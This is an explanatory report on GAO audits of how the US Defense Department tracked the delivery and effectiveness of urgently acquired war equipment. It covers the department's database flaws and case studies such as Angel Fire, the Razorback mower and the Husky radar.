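# GAO findings on tracking and evaluating urgently acquired US military equipment after fielding

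## How the US military buys equipment urgently, and how GAO audits it

The US Department of Defense (DOD) uses the term "urgent need" for a commander's request for something whose absence could lead to deaths or make a near-term mission fail. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American units made thousands of these requests, for equipment including bomb detectors, vehicle armor, surveillance aircraft and satellite telephones. DOD handled them through special processes that bypassed much of its ordinary system for buying weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined these processes repeatedly to learn how fast the equipment arrived and whether DOD had any way to find out if it worked once troops were using it.

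Most of the evidence comes from three GAO reports. *Warfighter Support* (April 2010) examines whether DOD could assess its urgent-needs processes and what was slowing them down. *Warfighter Support* (March 2011) covers the whole department and identifies at least 31 offices involved in urgent needs, at a cost of at least $76.9 billion over six years. *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (April 2012) measures how quickly DOD developed equipment and fielded it, or delivered it to the units that would use it, for a sample of joint needs, which affect more than one military service.

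### Why ordinary acquisition was too slow

DOD ordinarily buys weapons through three separate systems, and GAO gave typical times for each. In the requirements system, officials identify what the forces lack and recommend how to fill the gap. They can take an average of up to 10 months just to validate a need, or confirm that it is genuine and deserves a response. The budgeting system follows the calendar, and nearly two years pass between planning and the start of spending. The acquisition system, in which program offices develop and procure the equipment, generally takes two years or more to deliver it, and some weapons have taken decades.

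Insurgents changed their methods much faster than that. Their best-known weapon was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb often buried in or beside a road. In October 2006 commanders endorsed a Marine Corps request for blast armor on the underside of medium trucks. The trucks already pushed rollers ahead of them to set off mines before the cab reached them. The Marines expected insurgents to adapt so that the blast would still hit the cab, and wanted the armor before then.

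To buy equipment this quickly, DOD knowingly accepted more risk than usual in cost, schedule and performance. Thomas Dee, who directed the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell (JRAC), the Pentagon office that manages joint requests, explained the tradeoff at a March 2011 House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Equipping the Warfighter in Afghanistan* (2011). In war, lateness is often the risk DOD can least accept. Officials therefore look for something "good enough", which might mean 70 or 80 percent of what the commander asked for.

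It is hard to judge from Washington whether 70 percent is enough. Dee described assessments by military testers in the theater (the region where the fighting takes place) as a way to find out. Buying quickly therefore postpones part of the evaluation until after delivery, and it matters whether anyone then carries it out.

### The Army, Marine Corps and joint processes

Each military service has its own process for urgent needs. GAO focused on the Army, Marine Corps, and joint processes because they received most of the requests. When GAO began its work in 2008, the Air Force had one active request and the Navy had eight.

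The Army has the oldest process, the Operational Needs Statement, which it set up in 1987 so that unit commanders could ask for new equipment or capabilities. In late 2003 it widened the process to cover units that were deploying in unfamiliar roles and whose authorized equipment no longer matched the job. An artillery unit deploying as infantry, for example, needs fewer howitzers and more armored vehicles. Such a unit was asking for more of something the Army already owned, but it used the same process as a unit asking for something that did not exist.

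The Marine Corps created its Urgent Universal Needs Statement in November 2003, for forces already deployed or preparing to deploy, and put its Combat Development Command in charge.

The joint process developed in stages between 2002 and 2005. In 2002 Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to write procedures for quickly buying items that were already under development or commercially available. The Deputy Secretary ordered the creation of JRAC in September 2004 and, in a memo that November, defined urgent operational needs and set a 120-day limit for the most pressing ones. In July 2005 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction on how commands should submit joint needs and how headquarters should approve them. A need qualifies as joint if it extends across a theater or several services and falls outside both ordinary acquisition and the services' own urgent processes.

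JRAC officials told GAO that they had found the 120-day limit difficult to meet and had come to work with a range of 120 days to two years, although nobody had added this range to the guidance. GAO noted that Congress later wrote a range of 2 to 24 months into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011. Whether urgent equipment arrived "on time" therefore depends heavily on which standard is used.

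### Two offices and a legal power

JRAC's job was to find a sponsor for each approved joint need and to remove obstacles. The sponsor is the service or agency that pays for the equipment and delivers it. JRAC had no authority to allocate money, but for some years it could help sponsors with money from the Iraq Freedom Fund, a special wartime account. According to GAO, about $442.5 million from that account went to joint urgent needs in fiscal years 2005 to 2008, and it helped pay for 31 of an estimated 102 approved needs that did not concern IEDs. The fund provided nothing in 2009 and 2010. JRAC then depended on the services, whose officials told GAO that they were reluctant to spend their own budgets on a joint need without assurance that they would be repaid.

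Unlike JRAC, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) had its own appropriation from Congress, which came to nearly $16 billion through fiscal year 2009. JIEDDO grew out of a 2003 Army task force, took its lasting form in 2006 and reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. JRAC generally passed IED-related needs to JIEDDO, and these made up about 55 percent of the roughly 225 joint requests that JRAC officials estimated they had received since 2004. A Deputy Secretary's decision prevented JIEDDO from buying platforms such as vehicles and aircraft, so officials had to split one request for aerial surveillance, with JIEDDO paying for the sensors and the Marine Corps arranging the aircraft.

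Congress granted the Secretary of Defense rapid acquisition authority in the authorization act for fiscal year 2005. To use it, the Secretary must personally determine in writing that DOD urgently needs certain equipment to eliminate a deficiency that has resulted in combat deaths. The Secretary then names a senior official to obtain the equipment, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days. That official may waive laws and regulations that would needlessly slow the purchase. The waivers can cover how DOD establishes the requirement, develops and tests the equipment, and chooses a supplier. The Secretary may also draw on any DOD money available for that fiscal year. The original ceiling was $100 million a year.

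Secretaries seldom used this power. GAO found four uses from 2005 through 2009, worth a total of $170 million. Two paid for devices that jam the signals of remote-controlled bombs, and two paid for an unmanned aircraft called Sky Warrior. JRAC officials said the services showed little interest in requesting it because redirected money could disrupt their existing programs. In 2011 Congress doubled the ceiling to $200 million. GAO reported that Congress also extended the power to deficiencies that cause casualties, whereas the earlier law had required deaths. Waiving testing rules means equipment may reach troops with less evidence than usual, which strengthens the case for gathering evidence afterwards. However, only three projects came through this route in its first five years, so it can account for very little of the urgent equipment in the field.

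### One request from initiation to delivery

To compare the three processes, GAO divided each into seven phases: initiation, theater endorsement, command validation, headquarters approval, funding, contract award, and production and initial fielding. A joint request for satellite terminals in Iraq shows how these phases work.

The commander of Multi-National Corps-Iraq wanted more portable terminals so that troops at border crossings, security stations and remote outposts could exchange classified voice and data traffic. In the initiation step, an officer with the rank of colonel or higher submits such a request, either naming a product or just describing what the unit cannot do. In the theater endorsement step, the senior command in the war zone reviews the request and forwards it. The command endorsed the request for terminals on August 6, 2007.

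The combatant command, the headquarters that runs operations in a region, handles command validation. For Iraq and Afghanistan this was US Central Command. A joint request then goes to the Joint Staff in Washington for headquarters approval. Officials there check that the need is real and urgent and look for existing programs that could meet it sooner. JRAC assigns a sponsor. Dee told the House Armed Services Committee that the Joint Staff aimed to finish its part in 14 days and JRAC in 30. Some requests took longer.

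The terminals were delayed in the funding phase. In October 2007 JRAC and the Army agreed that about $3 million from the Iraq Freedom Fund would pay for a first contract, and that the Army would order more terminals once it received its supplemental war funding. JRAC did not transfer the $3 million until February 2008, a delay its officials blamed on personnel changes and a lack of influence. The Army awarded the contract in July, eleven months after endorsement and the same month that its supplemental money arrived. The terminals used off-the-shelf parts but needed custom-made travel cases, which took a little extra time. Initial fielding came in October 2008, 428 days after endorsement.

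The seven phases end with initial fielding, which means only that the first units have the equipment. In another of GAO's cases, the Army had approved about 10,000 protection kits for the gunners of armored vehicles. GAO stopped timing that request in January 2009, and by February the Army had shipped 125 kits. More importantly, none of the phases covers the period when soldiers use the equipment and learn whether it meets the need.

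GAO drew up the phases to measure how responsive the processes were, so ending them at delivery makes sense. The process chart in GAO's 2012 report, which is also about speed, ends there too. In 2011, GAO examined how DOD managed urgent needs as a whole and used a different list of six activities. The first four (validation, facilitation, sourcing and execution) run from the review of a request to the fielding of the equipment. The fifth, tracking, is collecting performance data and users' feedback on whether the equipment met the need. The sixth is deciding whether to transition the equipment to a program of record (a permanent acquisition program with its own budget line), transfer it to a sponsor with temporary funding, or terminate it.

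William Solis, the GAO director responsible for the 2010 and 2011 reports, argued before the House Armed Services Committee that officials should track a request through initial fielding and then assess how effective the equipment was, whether troops used it as intended, and whether another combatant command might want it.

### How many requests there were

GAO took the following totals from the databases of the three processes.

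| Process | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 6,712 statements containing 21,864 requests | September 2006 to February 2010 |
| Marine Corps | 574 requests | December 2001 to November 2009 |
| Joint | 283 requests | August 2004 to February 2010 |

Adding these counts together would be misleading because they cover different periods and commands sometimes sent the same need through more than one process. The Marine Corps count starts almost two years before the Corps formally created its process. In June 2007, Army and joint requests for the same model of X-ray van, for use at vehicle checkpoints in Iraq, were endorsed within days of each other.

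In 2009 the Army received about 290 urgent requests a month. GAO gives the prewar level as about 20 a year in one passage and fewer than 10 a year in another. The Army had not added headquarters staff to handle the increase.

Most of this growth had little to do with new technology. Army requirements officials told GAO that about 97 percent of the Army's statements asked to reallocate equipment that was already available. They estimated that units had requested more than 557,000 individual pieces of equipment through the Army process. If the 97 percent held over the whole period, only around 200 of the 6,712 statements sought something new. That figure is rough because it relies on the officials' estimate, but it puts the Army's demand for new capabilities much closer to the Marine Corps and joint totals than the table suggests. The number of new systems sent to war was therefore far lower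 than 21,864. The distinction also matters for evaluation, because the Army presumably knows a fair amount about equipment it already owns, though perhaps less about how that equipment performs in an unfamiliar role.

### What a GAO audit involves

GAO often works at the request of Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the 2010 review, and members of the House asked for the 2012 review. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, started the 2011 review on his own authority. All three were performance audits, in which auditors begin with stated questions and must, under government auditing standards, obtain enough suitable evidence to give a reasonable basis for their answers.

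For the 2010 report, the auditors visited units in Iraq, read the guidance, interviewed officials and checked database entries against source documents. Some entries were too incomplete to rely on, so the auditors built their own chronologies for 23 requests, of which 11 were joint, 6 came from the Army and 6 from the Marine Corps. They chose these for their variety and importance, and excluded requests for items that the Army already procured. The sample was not random, and GAO warned that it does not represent urgent needs in general. The auditors also asked users in the theater whether the equipment was sufficient, but did not test it themselves.

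GAO then assessed its findings against the November 1999 edition of the federal internal control standards. Internal control, also called management control, covers the policies, procedures and practices that give an agency reasonable assurance of meeting its objectives. Under the standards, an agency must define authority, responsibilities and reporting lines, and it must document events accurately and keep the records. It must also monitor the quality of its performance over time, as part of normal operations, so that someone can act when a problem appears. Managers work out the detailed procedures themselves.

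A finding that DOD did not meet these standards does not by itself show how well the equipment worked. For example, GAO concluded in 2010 that DOD could not fully measure the effectiveness of the equipment it had fielded. Much of that equipment may have been excellent, or much of it may have been useless.

GAO gives DOD a draft of each report, and DOD replies to the recommendations in writing. DOD "concurs" when it agrees with a recommendation, and may "partially concur" when it accepts the aim but prefers another way of reaching it. For example, in 2010 GAO proposed a new executive council to make funding decisions, and DOD partially concurred because it intended to use existing senior councils. DOD concurred with four of the nine recommendations that year and partially concurred with the other five. It concurred with all the recommendations from 2011 and 2012.

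DOD responded to several of the 2010 recommendations by promising new policy, but a year later Dee admitted to the House Armed Services Committee that the promised directive still did not exist.

GAO tracks its recommendations after publishing them. According to its 2009 review of past recommendations to DOD, GAO classifies each one as open, closed and implemented, or closed but not implemented. Of the nine from 2010, GAO now lists eight as "Closed – Implemented" and one, on the Army's guidance, as "Closed – Not Implemented". One of the implemented recommendations called for a formal channel through which the services would report how well fielded equipment had met joint needs. GAO cited two 2012 documents in closing it. A directive requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to establish procedures for such assessments by the combatant commands, and a manual requires an assessment from whichever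 organization stated the original requirement. These documents establish that assessments are required, but separate evidence is needed to show whether officials wrote them.

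## Audits of the databases: what was recorded about fielded equipment

The joint, Army and Marine Corps processes each had a database of urgent requests. In 2010 GAO found that these databases had unreliable information on delivery and none on whether the equipment worked. A dated receipt from the unit that requested the equipment shows that it arrived, and an inventory updated whenever the equipment moves shows where it is now. Only users' reports or performance measurements can show whether it worked.

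### The three systems and how GAO tested them

US Central Command managed the joint requests in a database that it added to one of its existing websites in 2005. The Army's system, the Equipment Common Operating Picture, began operating in September 2006. This classified web application tracked each request from the submitting unit through all phases of the process. According to its user's guide, the Army designed it to simplify requests, speed up approval and keep everyone involved informed. In August 2007 the Marine Corps introduced the Virtual Universal Urgent Needs Statement, which replaced a tracking system that staff updated by hand.

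According to GAO's appendix on scope and methodology, the auditors interviewed officials who knew the systems, read the guidance and procedures where they could get them, and carried out "limited electronic testing", which included comparing values in the databases with source documents. To check an approval date, for example, an auditor would look for the document that records the approval and could correct the entry if the dates differed. Without that document, nobody can tell whether the entry is right.

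GAO found that some types of entry were accurate and sufficiently documented. Others were incomplete, and GAO judged them insufficiently reliable for reporting on specific requests or for producing useful management reports on overall results. GAO published no error rates. It described the test results with words like "often", "rarely" and "usually", and the appendix does not give the number of records that the auditors compared.

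### What happened to the records after approval

The joint and Army systems generally held documents for the early milestones, such as endorsement by the theater command and approval at headquarters. Once a request passed to the acquisition offices that would buy and deliver the equipment, GAO wrote, "visibility into subsequent actions is largely lost". The joint system rarely contained detailed information or supporting documents on funding, contract award, production or fielding. The Army system contained nothing on acquisition milestones after officials had approved a funding strategy.

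GAO traced these gaps to DOD's guidance, which set no standards for collecting and managing the data. The two systems also could not produce summary reports for managers or a complete history of when requests finished each phase. Managers would have had trouble seeing whether the process was getting faster or slower, even if the entries had been accurate.

The faults differed between systems, and the Marine Corps system appears only in the ones that all three shared.

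| Fault that GAO reported in 2010 | Joint | Army | Marine Corps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone data often incomplete and unreliable | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Little or no information after handover to acquisition offices | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Date of data entry stored as the milestone date | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Requests closed by default after 120 days | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
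| No summary reports or complete history of phases | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Managers unable to see the other systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No information on whether equipment worked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GAO may have found the Marine Corps records better or just written less about them, so "not mentioned" does not mean that the system passed a test.

In September 2007 the Naval Audit Service, the Navy's internal auditor, reported on 29 Marine Corps requests and concluded that the urgent-needs process "was not effective". The trade publication InsideDefense.com obtained the audit, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, summarized it and made it freely available. According to POGO's *Government Audit*, the Marine Corps could not track where many of its requests stood, and the auditors found that the effectiveness of the process could not be measured. Identifying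 and validating a solution took about six months on average, which the auditors called excessive for urgently needed equipment.

The audit appeared only weeks after the new Marine Corps system began operating, so it presumably describes the period when staff updated records by hand. GAO's 2010 report contains no similar complaints, which is weak evidence of some improvement.

### Dates of entry and dates of events

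The joint system contained the most detailed descriptive information of the three. However, GAO found that its milestone dates showed when someone entered the milestone in the system, which could be later than when it happened. The database usually lacked documents that an auditor could have used to determine the true date.

If a database records the date of data entry as the fielding date, an on-time delivery can appear late. In a hypothetical case, a theater command endorses a joint request on March 1, and the first units receive the equipment 110 days later, on June 19. This is within DOD's 120-day limit for the most pressing needs. A staff officer enters the delivery on July 29, and the database stores that date as the fielding date. The delivery time calculated from the database is then 150 days, which is 30 days over the limit.

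The error can also go in the other direction. Suppose the officer enters the delivery on the correct day, but had entered the endorsement 50 days late, on April 20. The database now shows a delivery time of 60 days. The general rule is:

measured time = true time + delay in entering the last date − delay in entering the first date

If the two delays are equal, the measured time is correct even though both dates are wrong, but there is no reason to expect equal delays. The joint system had thinner documentation for the later phases, so the dates for those phases may have been entered after a longer delay, which would make deliveries look slower than they were. This is a guess, since GAO did not report how long the delays were.

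Late entry also makes it harder to see where a delay occurred. If the officer in the example enters the contract award and the delivery on the same afternoon, the database will show that production took no time. The manufacturer's production time will appear as time spent waiting for a contract, so a manager who wants to speed up the process will look for the delay in contracting instead of production.

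### The Army's rule for closing requests

Under Army policy, system managers were to close a request 120 days after its scheduled fielding date if they had received no information about actual fielding. GAO warned that the Army might therefore close some requests without confirming that the equipment had arrived. This period is separate from the joint limit in the previous example.

The rule keeps files from staying open indefinitely when nobody reports back. But a report may be missing because the unit received the equipment and never filed one, because the unit went home before the equipment came, or because the contractor is running late. Since the period starts from the scheduled date, a shipment more than four months behind schedule can have its file closed while it is still on the way. The rule is therefore quite likely to hide the worst delays, which managers most need to know about.

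A second invented example shows how default closure affects a delivery rate. Out of 100 requests, the Army knows that 70 led to delivery and 10 did not. It closed the remaining 20 because it heard nothing.

- If none of the 20 arrived, the true delivery rate is 70 percent.
- If all of them arrived, it is 90 percent.

The records cannot narrow this range. An official who counts every closed request as a delivery will report 90 percent, the highest possible figure. One who leaves out the 20 unknown cases will report 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent. This assumes that the unknown cases went as well as the others, though they may well have gone worse.

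More records of the same quality would not narrow the range either. With 10,000 requests in the same proportions, it would still be 70 to 90 percent. Only finding out what happened in the unknown cases would narrow it. If someone contacted the 20 units and learned that 12 had received their equipment, the rate would be 82 percent. Contacting even a few of them at random would give a rough estimate. Giving these requests a separate status, such as "closed, delivery unconfirmed", would also let later readers see how many there were. GAO did not report how many requests the Army had closed under its rule, so the equivalent range for the real data cannot be calculated.

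### Why GAO turned to case studies

GAO had planned to assess how quickly DOD responded to urgent requests, but the databases could not show when DOD had funded, acquired or fielded the equipment. They were reliable enough in some respects for choosing cases. The auditors selected 23 case studies, about one in every 200, from 49 joint, 4,054 Army and 524 Marine Corps requests, and worked out the dates from interviews and documents.

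GAO used a smaller sample whose dates it could check, although this meant that it could not generalize its findings. A larger sample drawn straight from the databases would have taken less work and covered far more requests. But averaging thousands of dates would not correct them if staff tended to enter them late, and any dates that nobody entered would still be missing.

Gaps in the records still limited the case studies. The auditors found that documents showing when troops first recognized a need were inconsistent and often unavailable. They could calculate the time between the drafting of a request and its endorsement by the theater command in only 13 cases, where it ranged from 6 to 446 days. GAO's delivery times start at endorsement, so they exclude this earlier wait.

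GAO recommended that DOD set standards for documenting milestones, including funding, acquisition, fielding and assessment, and that it update the databases so that they could produce reports. DOD agreed and promised new policy, but GAO replied that it was unclear whether the policy would set standards for accurate data. The Joint Staff and JRAC were also exploring ways for the urgent-needs systems to exchange data, but the work was at a very early stage and officials could not say when they would finish it.

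### Separate systems across the department in 2011

For its 2011 review, GAO questioned many more offices, both in writing and through interviews. The Joint Staff and each of the services used electronic databases to follow equipment through the urgent-needs process. Other offices used less formal methods, and some sent e-mails asking for feedback. A unit's reply can be very useful, but it may stay in one person's inbox and is hard to combine with replies about other equipment.

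More than a third of the offices involved did not collect or did not provide the information that the joint or service databases needed for tracking. GAO did not say how many offices had never collected the information and how many had it but did not share it. The second problem is much easier to fix, because nobody has to start gathering the information.

GAO gave the example of one program office that developed urgently needed equipment and tracked its effectiveness through operational readiness, which normally means the extent to which equipment is in working order and available for use. The office did not send these figures to the joint database or to any of the services' databases. Its officials thought that the combatant command, the Joint Staff or the service offices that maintained the databases should collect the information. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell (JRAC), which by then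 maintained the joint database, told GAO that it took its data from the other databases and so depended on what DOD's components had entered there.

DOD as a whole probably had more information about its urgently bought equipment than its central databases showed. But that information was of little use to a commander or budget official who had to make a decision and did not know which office held it.

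Readiness figures would in any case have only partly shown whether equipment met the request it was acquired for. Low readiness is a useful warning, since equipment that is constantly broken cannot do its job, but equipment can have high readiness and still not meet the request. The Angel Fire surveillance aircraft, for example, worked only in daylight, so it could not meet a request for surveillance around the clock even when it worked perfectly.

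Officials at the combatant commands, which had requested the equipment, told GAO that they could view the joint database but not the services' databases. Officials at one command said they had "zero visibility" into the urgent needs that the services were handling. They wanted a single global database that would track all joint and service needs through development and up to the decision about what to keep. With that access, a command could see that a service was already developing something its own troops needed. The 2010 audit had found that managers of the joint, Army and Marine Corps processes also could not check each other's systems for existing solutions.

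DOD also could not readily identify what its urgent-needs efforts had cost. The total of at least $76.9 billion comes from figures that the offices reported to GAO, which converted them to 2010 dollars. This total is a minimum because some offices gave no funding data and the list of offices was incomplete.

In April 2010 the Army's Vice Chief of Staff ordered the development of a shared system, separate from the request database, to give a common view of rapid acquisition and equipping. A year later the Army had not deployed it. Army officials told GAO that the organizations involved could not agree on how to share information or on who would be responsible for the system. The program office with the readiness figures had also been held up by a lack of agreement about who was responsible.

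### Where the equipment was

A request database is of little use once a request is closed, so the Army needed an inventory to find the equipment afterwards. In September 2011, as US forces were preparing to leave Iraq, GAO reported that the Army had no system to track, monitor and manage its inventory of tactical nonstandard equipment. Equipment is nonstandard if it is issued to units without being on their authorized lists. The Army had bought the tactical items commercially or ready-made and rushed them to the field outside normal budgeting and acquisition, often in response to urgent needs.

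Army documents from March 2011 list about 523,000 pieces of nonstandard equipment in Iraq, worth more than $4 billion and making up about 47 percent of all Army equipment there. Around $2.5 billion of this was property that contractors managed for the government, a category that includes fire trucks and laundry equipment. Despite these totals, Army officials repeatedly told GAO that they could not see the full range of tactical nonstandard equipment in the region. In 2010, officials at the Army's headquarters for the region had said that they had low confidence in the accountability and visibility of nonstandard equipment in general, although the Army had a database that catalogued the types in Iraq.

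GAO said that, as a result, the Army could not project the cost of repairing and maintaining the tactical equipment. It also said the Army might overlook better or cheaper equipment when deciding what to adopt permanently, because officials did not know about it.

The Army kept much better track of the items it shipped from Iraq to Sierra Army Depot in California, which received most of the excess nontactical equipment, including computers and generators. Depot staff unpacked and inventoried each shipment, checked whether the items were serviceable and entered them in the depot's property book. By April 14, 2011, the depot had received 22,507 items. It had shipped out 8,548 and still had 13,217, and staff had found that the other 742 were parts of larger items.

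This suggests that the Army could locate equipment when a single organization had custody of it and recorded each movement, though it does not prove that every item was in the right place. Tracking equipment in a war zone is considerably harder, because units move, hand equipment over to their replacements and lose some of it in combat. The depot could also record only what reached it.

### Whether the equipment worked

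None of the three databases that GAO tested in 2010 included information on the effectiveness of fielded equipment. Correcting the dates and following up every unconfirmed delivery would not have changed this. In the invented example of 100 requests, if follow-up established that exactly 82 led to delivery, the share that gave troops something that met their need could still be anywhere from 0 to 82 percent.

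Outside the databases, the Army assessed equipment from its own urgent-needs process and equipment it sponsored for joint needs. The Marine Corps was developing a similar procedure. The Army made its results available to joint officials, but GAO found that they focused on matters specific to Army personnel and processes. The Joint Staff and JRAC could not learn from them how far the equipment had met the combatant command's need, or whether DOD should keep it for the long term.

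## Case studies and schedule samples: what was delivered, when, and whether it worked

The databases lacked reliable delivery dates and had no performance data, so GAO gathered its own evidence on individual requests. It examined 23 cases in detail for its 2010 report and measured delivery times for a larger sample of joint needs in its 2012 report. Most of this evidence concerns speed, and the little on performance comes from a few of the 2010 cases.

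### How GAO chose the 23 cases

GAO considered only requests that began after the latest changes to each process, which meant after August, September or October 2006, depending on the process. It removed most requests that had not yet led to a delivery. It then chose cases that covered different kinds of need, including communications, protection and surveillance. It favored requests that commanders had called high priority and those where two processes might be duplicating work. It also included a few requests that had not led to a delivery but stood out for their visibility, cost or scope.

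In all but two of the report's cases, the first equipment arrived within two years of endorsement by the theater command. A high delivery rate was almost guaranteed, because the auditors had removed undelivered requests before choosing most of their cases. Other passages in the report suggest what the sample left out. In December 2007, US Central Command knew of 38 joint needs from the previous fiscal year that remained unresolved for lack of money. In June 2009, JRAC counted about 20 joint needs whose delivery dates were uncertain because of technical problems. One of these needs dated from May 2005, when commanders in Iraq asked for bomb-disposal suits and helmets with night vision. The Army and then JIEDDO had failed to develop a successful prototype.

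The sample also overrepresents joint requests. GAO studied more than a fifth of the joint requests it could choose from, but only about 1 percent of the Marine Corps requests and an even smaller share of the Army's. Totals for the 23 cases therefore mostly reflect problems with joint requests, which often involved new technology and arguments about who would pay.

Trouble getting funding slowed 11 of the 23 cases, and immature or complex technology slowed 14. Seven cases had both problems, so 18 had at least one. The remaining five include two requests for the Husky, a one-person mine-detection vehicle whose only manufacturer was already working at full capacity. Another was for satellite telephones. Units could buy these with their own money, but Army rules required an approved urgent request and then a separate check that the approval existed.

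In the 21 cases that reached the field, delivery took 175 to 621 days from theater endorsement, with a median of 428 days. None met DOD's 120-day limit for the most pressing needs.

### Angel Fire

Ground troops in Iraq wanted to detect snipers on rooftops and mortar teams beyond their line of sight, and to review recent activity in an area. They asked for aerial surveillance around the clock. Engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory had done the early work on a possible answer called Angel Fire, which used aircraft-mounted sensors to watch a wide area continuously. GAO's account gives the following sequence:

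- **November 2005:** The Marine Corps began looking for a new surveillance system that it could deploy within six months to a year.
- **September 2006:** The theater command endorsed the request.
- **December 2006:** JIEDDO determined that it could not provide surveillance at night because the infrared sensors were too immature.
- **February 2007:** Officials finished arranging about $34.5 million. JIEDDO's share was $19.5 million for sensors and their integration with the aircraft, and about $15 million for aircraft and services went through the Marine Corps process.
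- **September 2007:** The first equipment reached Iraq, 357 days after endorsement. It worked only in daylight.
- **December 2008:** The users withdrew their request.
- **March 2009:** Four aircraft with daytime sensors were awaiting transfer to the United States.

GAO presented Angel Fire as an example of missing feedback. The system stayed in the field for more than 18 months without meeting the need. Joint officials told GAO that the responsible service had not tracked the system's operational effectiveness or sent any feedback after initial fielding.

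JIEDDO knew about the nighttime problem two months before the funding was complete and about nine months before the first delivery, so nobody needed reports from Iraq to discover it. The Marine Corps and JIEDDO continued to invest in the program, and further studies showed that the infrared images were too poor to meet the requirement.

Feedback could have shown whether daylight-only surveillance was worth having. It may have been, since DOD was willing to accept equipment that was merely "good enough" and daytime coverage might have protected troops during those hours. GAO gives no evidence either way. The case does show that DOD could keep equipment in a war zone for over 18 months, knowing that it fell short of the request, while joint officials received no assessment of its value.

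### What GAO learned from users

The Razorback is a much clearer example of equipment that disappointed its users. US forces in Iraq had found that dense roadside vegetation hid bombs and insurgents, and DOD's policies ruled out chemical defoliants. The Army mounted a commercial mower on a long boom fitted to an armored five-ton truck. Testing had revealed many safety concerns, but the Army awarded a $2.35 million contract for 29 Razorbacks in June 2008 and shipped the first ones to Iraq in August.

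When GAO spoke to the soldiers who operated the truck, they had used it on two missions in the two months since they received it and finished training. On one mission, the boom could not reach the vegetation unless they drove the heavy truck onto soft ground, where it might get stuck. On the other, standing water prevented them from mowing. They disliked having to mow at 2 miles per hour and told GAO they could easily clear their routes without the truck.

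The Razorback arrived in 253 days, the fastest delivery of the nine joint requests that GAO followed to the field. The slowest, a thermal rifle sight for the Marine Corps, took 621 days and received a mixed response. Users could also hold the sight by hand to search for people, weapons and signs of bombs. After initial fielding began, experience in the field led the Marines to send sights back for a design change.

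The cases for which GAO reported something about usefulness, together with some others that this section discusses, are as follows.

| Equipment | Process | Days from theater endorsement to first delivery | Evidence of usefulness in GAO's case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razorback mower | Joint | 253 | Operators said they could do without it |
| Angel Fire | Joint and Marine Corps | 357 | Daytime surveillance only, against a request for 24 hours |
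| Satellite radio handsets | Joint | 474 | A general praised them highly, and the order grew from 20 to 500 |
| Husky-mounted radar | Joint | 497 | None reported |
| X-ray vans | Army and joint | 501 and 509 | None reported |
| Thermal rifle sights | Marine Corps | 621 | Mixed feedback and a design change |
| Active Denial System | Joint | Never fielded | None from the theater |

GAO's case studies cover 17 delivered products or services, counting each once, but include some judgment of usefulness for only four. The other 13 may have worked well, but without a judgment of them, it would be wrong to say that 2 out of 17 failed, even as a description of this small group.

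A random sample would have been a better basis for estimating how often equipment disappointed its users, but 23 cases would still have been too few for a precise estimate. If GAO had assessed 23 randomly chosen requests and found that 2 had failed, the failure rate in the sample would be about 9 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for all urgent requests would run from about 1 percent to 28 percent. That range would be consistent with failures being either rare or a serious general problem. No such interval can be calculated for the real cases because GAO did not choose them at random.

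### The Husky radar

In October 2007, a US-led task force in Afghanistan endorsed a request for a way to detect buried bombs that explode when a vehicle presses on a plate. The solution was the Husky Mounted Detection System, an experimental ground-penetrating radar for the Husky vehicle. It could detect bulk explosives, pressure plates and antitank mines under the road and mark their locations.

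In the summary of its report, GAO says this took 435 days, but in the main text and the case study it says 497. The dates support the longer figure. The command endorsed the request on October 20, 2007, and the first system reached Bagram Airfield in February 2009. Counting from the endorsement, 497 days ends on February 28, 2009, while 435 days ends on December 28, 2008, before the system arrived. GAO does not explain the shorter figure, which would fit a count that began in late December 2007, possibly at a later step in the process.

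GAO cites a more serious finding from the DOD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, which reported in December 2009 that JIEDDO had chosen to mass-produce the radar without first establishing its operational effectiveness and suitability. Operational effectiveness is how well ordinary users can carry out their mission with the equipment in realistic conditions. Suitability covers matters such as reliability and maintenance. The Inspector General's public list marks the report "For Official Use Only", so outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for this finding.

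An official involved in joint urgent needs gave GAO a more favorable account, saying the delay occurred because the radar had to be developed, tested and assessed for performance before anyone decided to buy it in large numbers. Testing officially began in March 2008, and JIEDDO approved the purchase of 30 systems that September. Both accounts could be accurate if the early tests examined the radar's technical performance but not how useful it would be to a unit clearing roads in Afghanistan.

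The Army kept buying the radar. Inside Defense reported a later $92.5 million contract for at least 180 systems and replacement parts. The DoD Inspector General (2016) concluded that contracting officials had probably overpaid by $27 million for the radar's spare parts, which confirms that the Army was still maintaining it. The continued purchases suggest that the radar was useful, but the Army may also have kept it because it had nothing better.

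Officials knew when they bought Angel Fire that it could not do everything the troops had asked. In the Husky case, however, the Inspector General found that they committed to large-scale production of the radar before they knew how well it would do the job. That risky decision may have turned out well, and waiting for better evidence would have left troops without the radar for longer.

### Active Denial and the mine rollers

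The two requests that never led to a delivery were both for the Active Denial System, a weapon that directs electromagnetic radiation at people and causes an intense but temporary burning sensation on the skin. It was meant to make people stop or leave without killing them, at distances well beyond the range of small arms. The Marines wanted it to disperse crowds and repel attackers, and the Camp Bucca detention center in Iraq wanted it to stop violence among detainees.

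DOD demonstrated a version of the weapon in October 2007 and selected it as the potential solution. The Marine Corps withdrew its request in January 2008. It considered the components too complex for extensive repairs in the field and expected the system's size and weight to limit its mobility. Damage to the large antenna would also have been a problem, because spares were difficult to store and replace.

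DOD did not want to use the weapon on detainees until someone had used and evaluated it in an operational setting. The Marine request might have provided that opportunity, but it was no longer active when Central Command withdrew the detention center's request in April 2008. DOD kept the system ready in case another need arose.

Officials may well have been right not to deploy a bulky, fragile weapon with no operational record, especially for use on people in custody, even though these two requests are failures in a simple count of deliveries. GAO's case study can show why officials stopped, but not how the weapon would have performed, because it never reached the theater.

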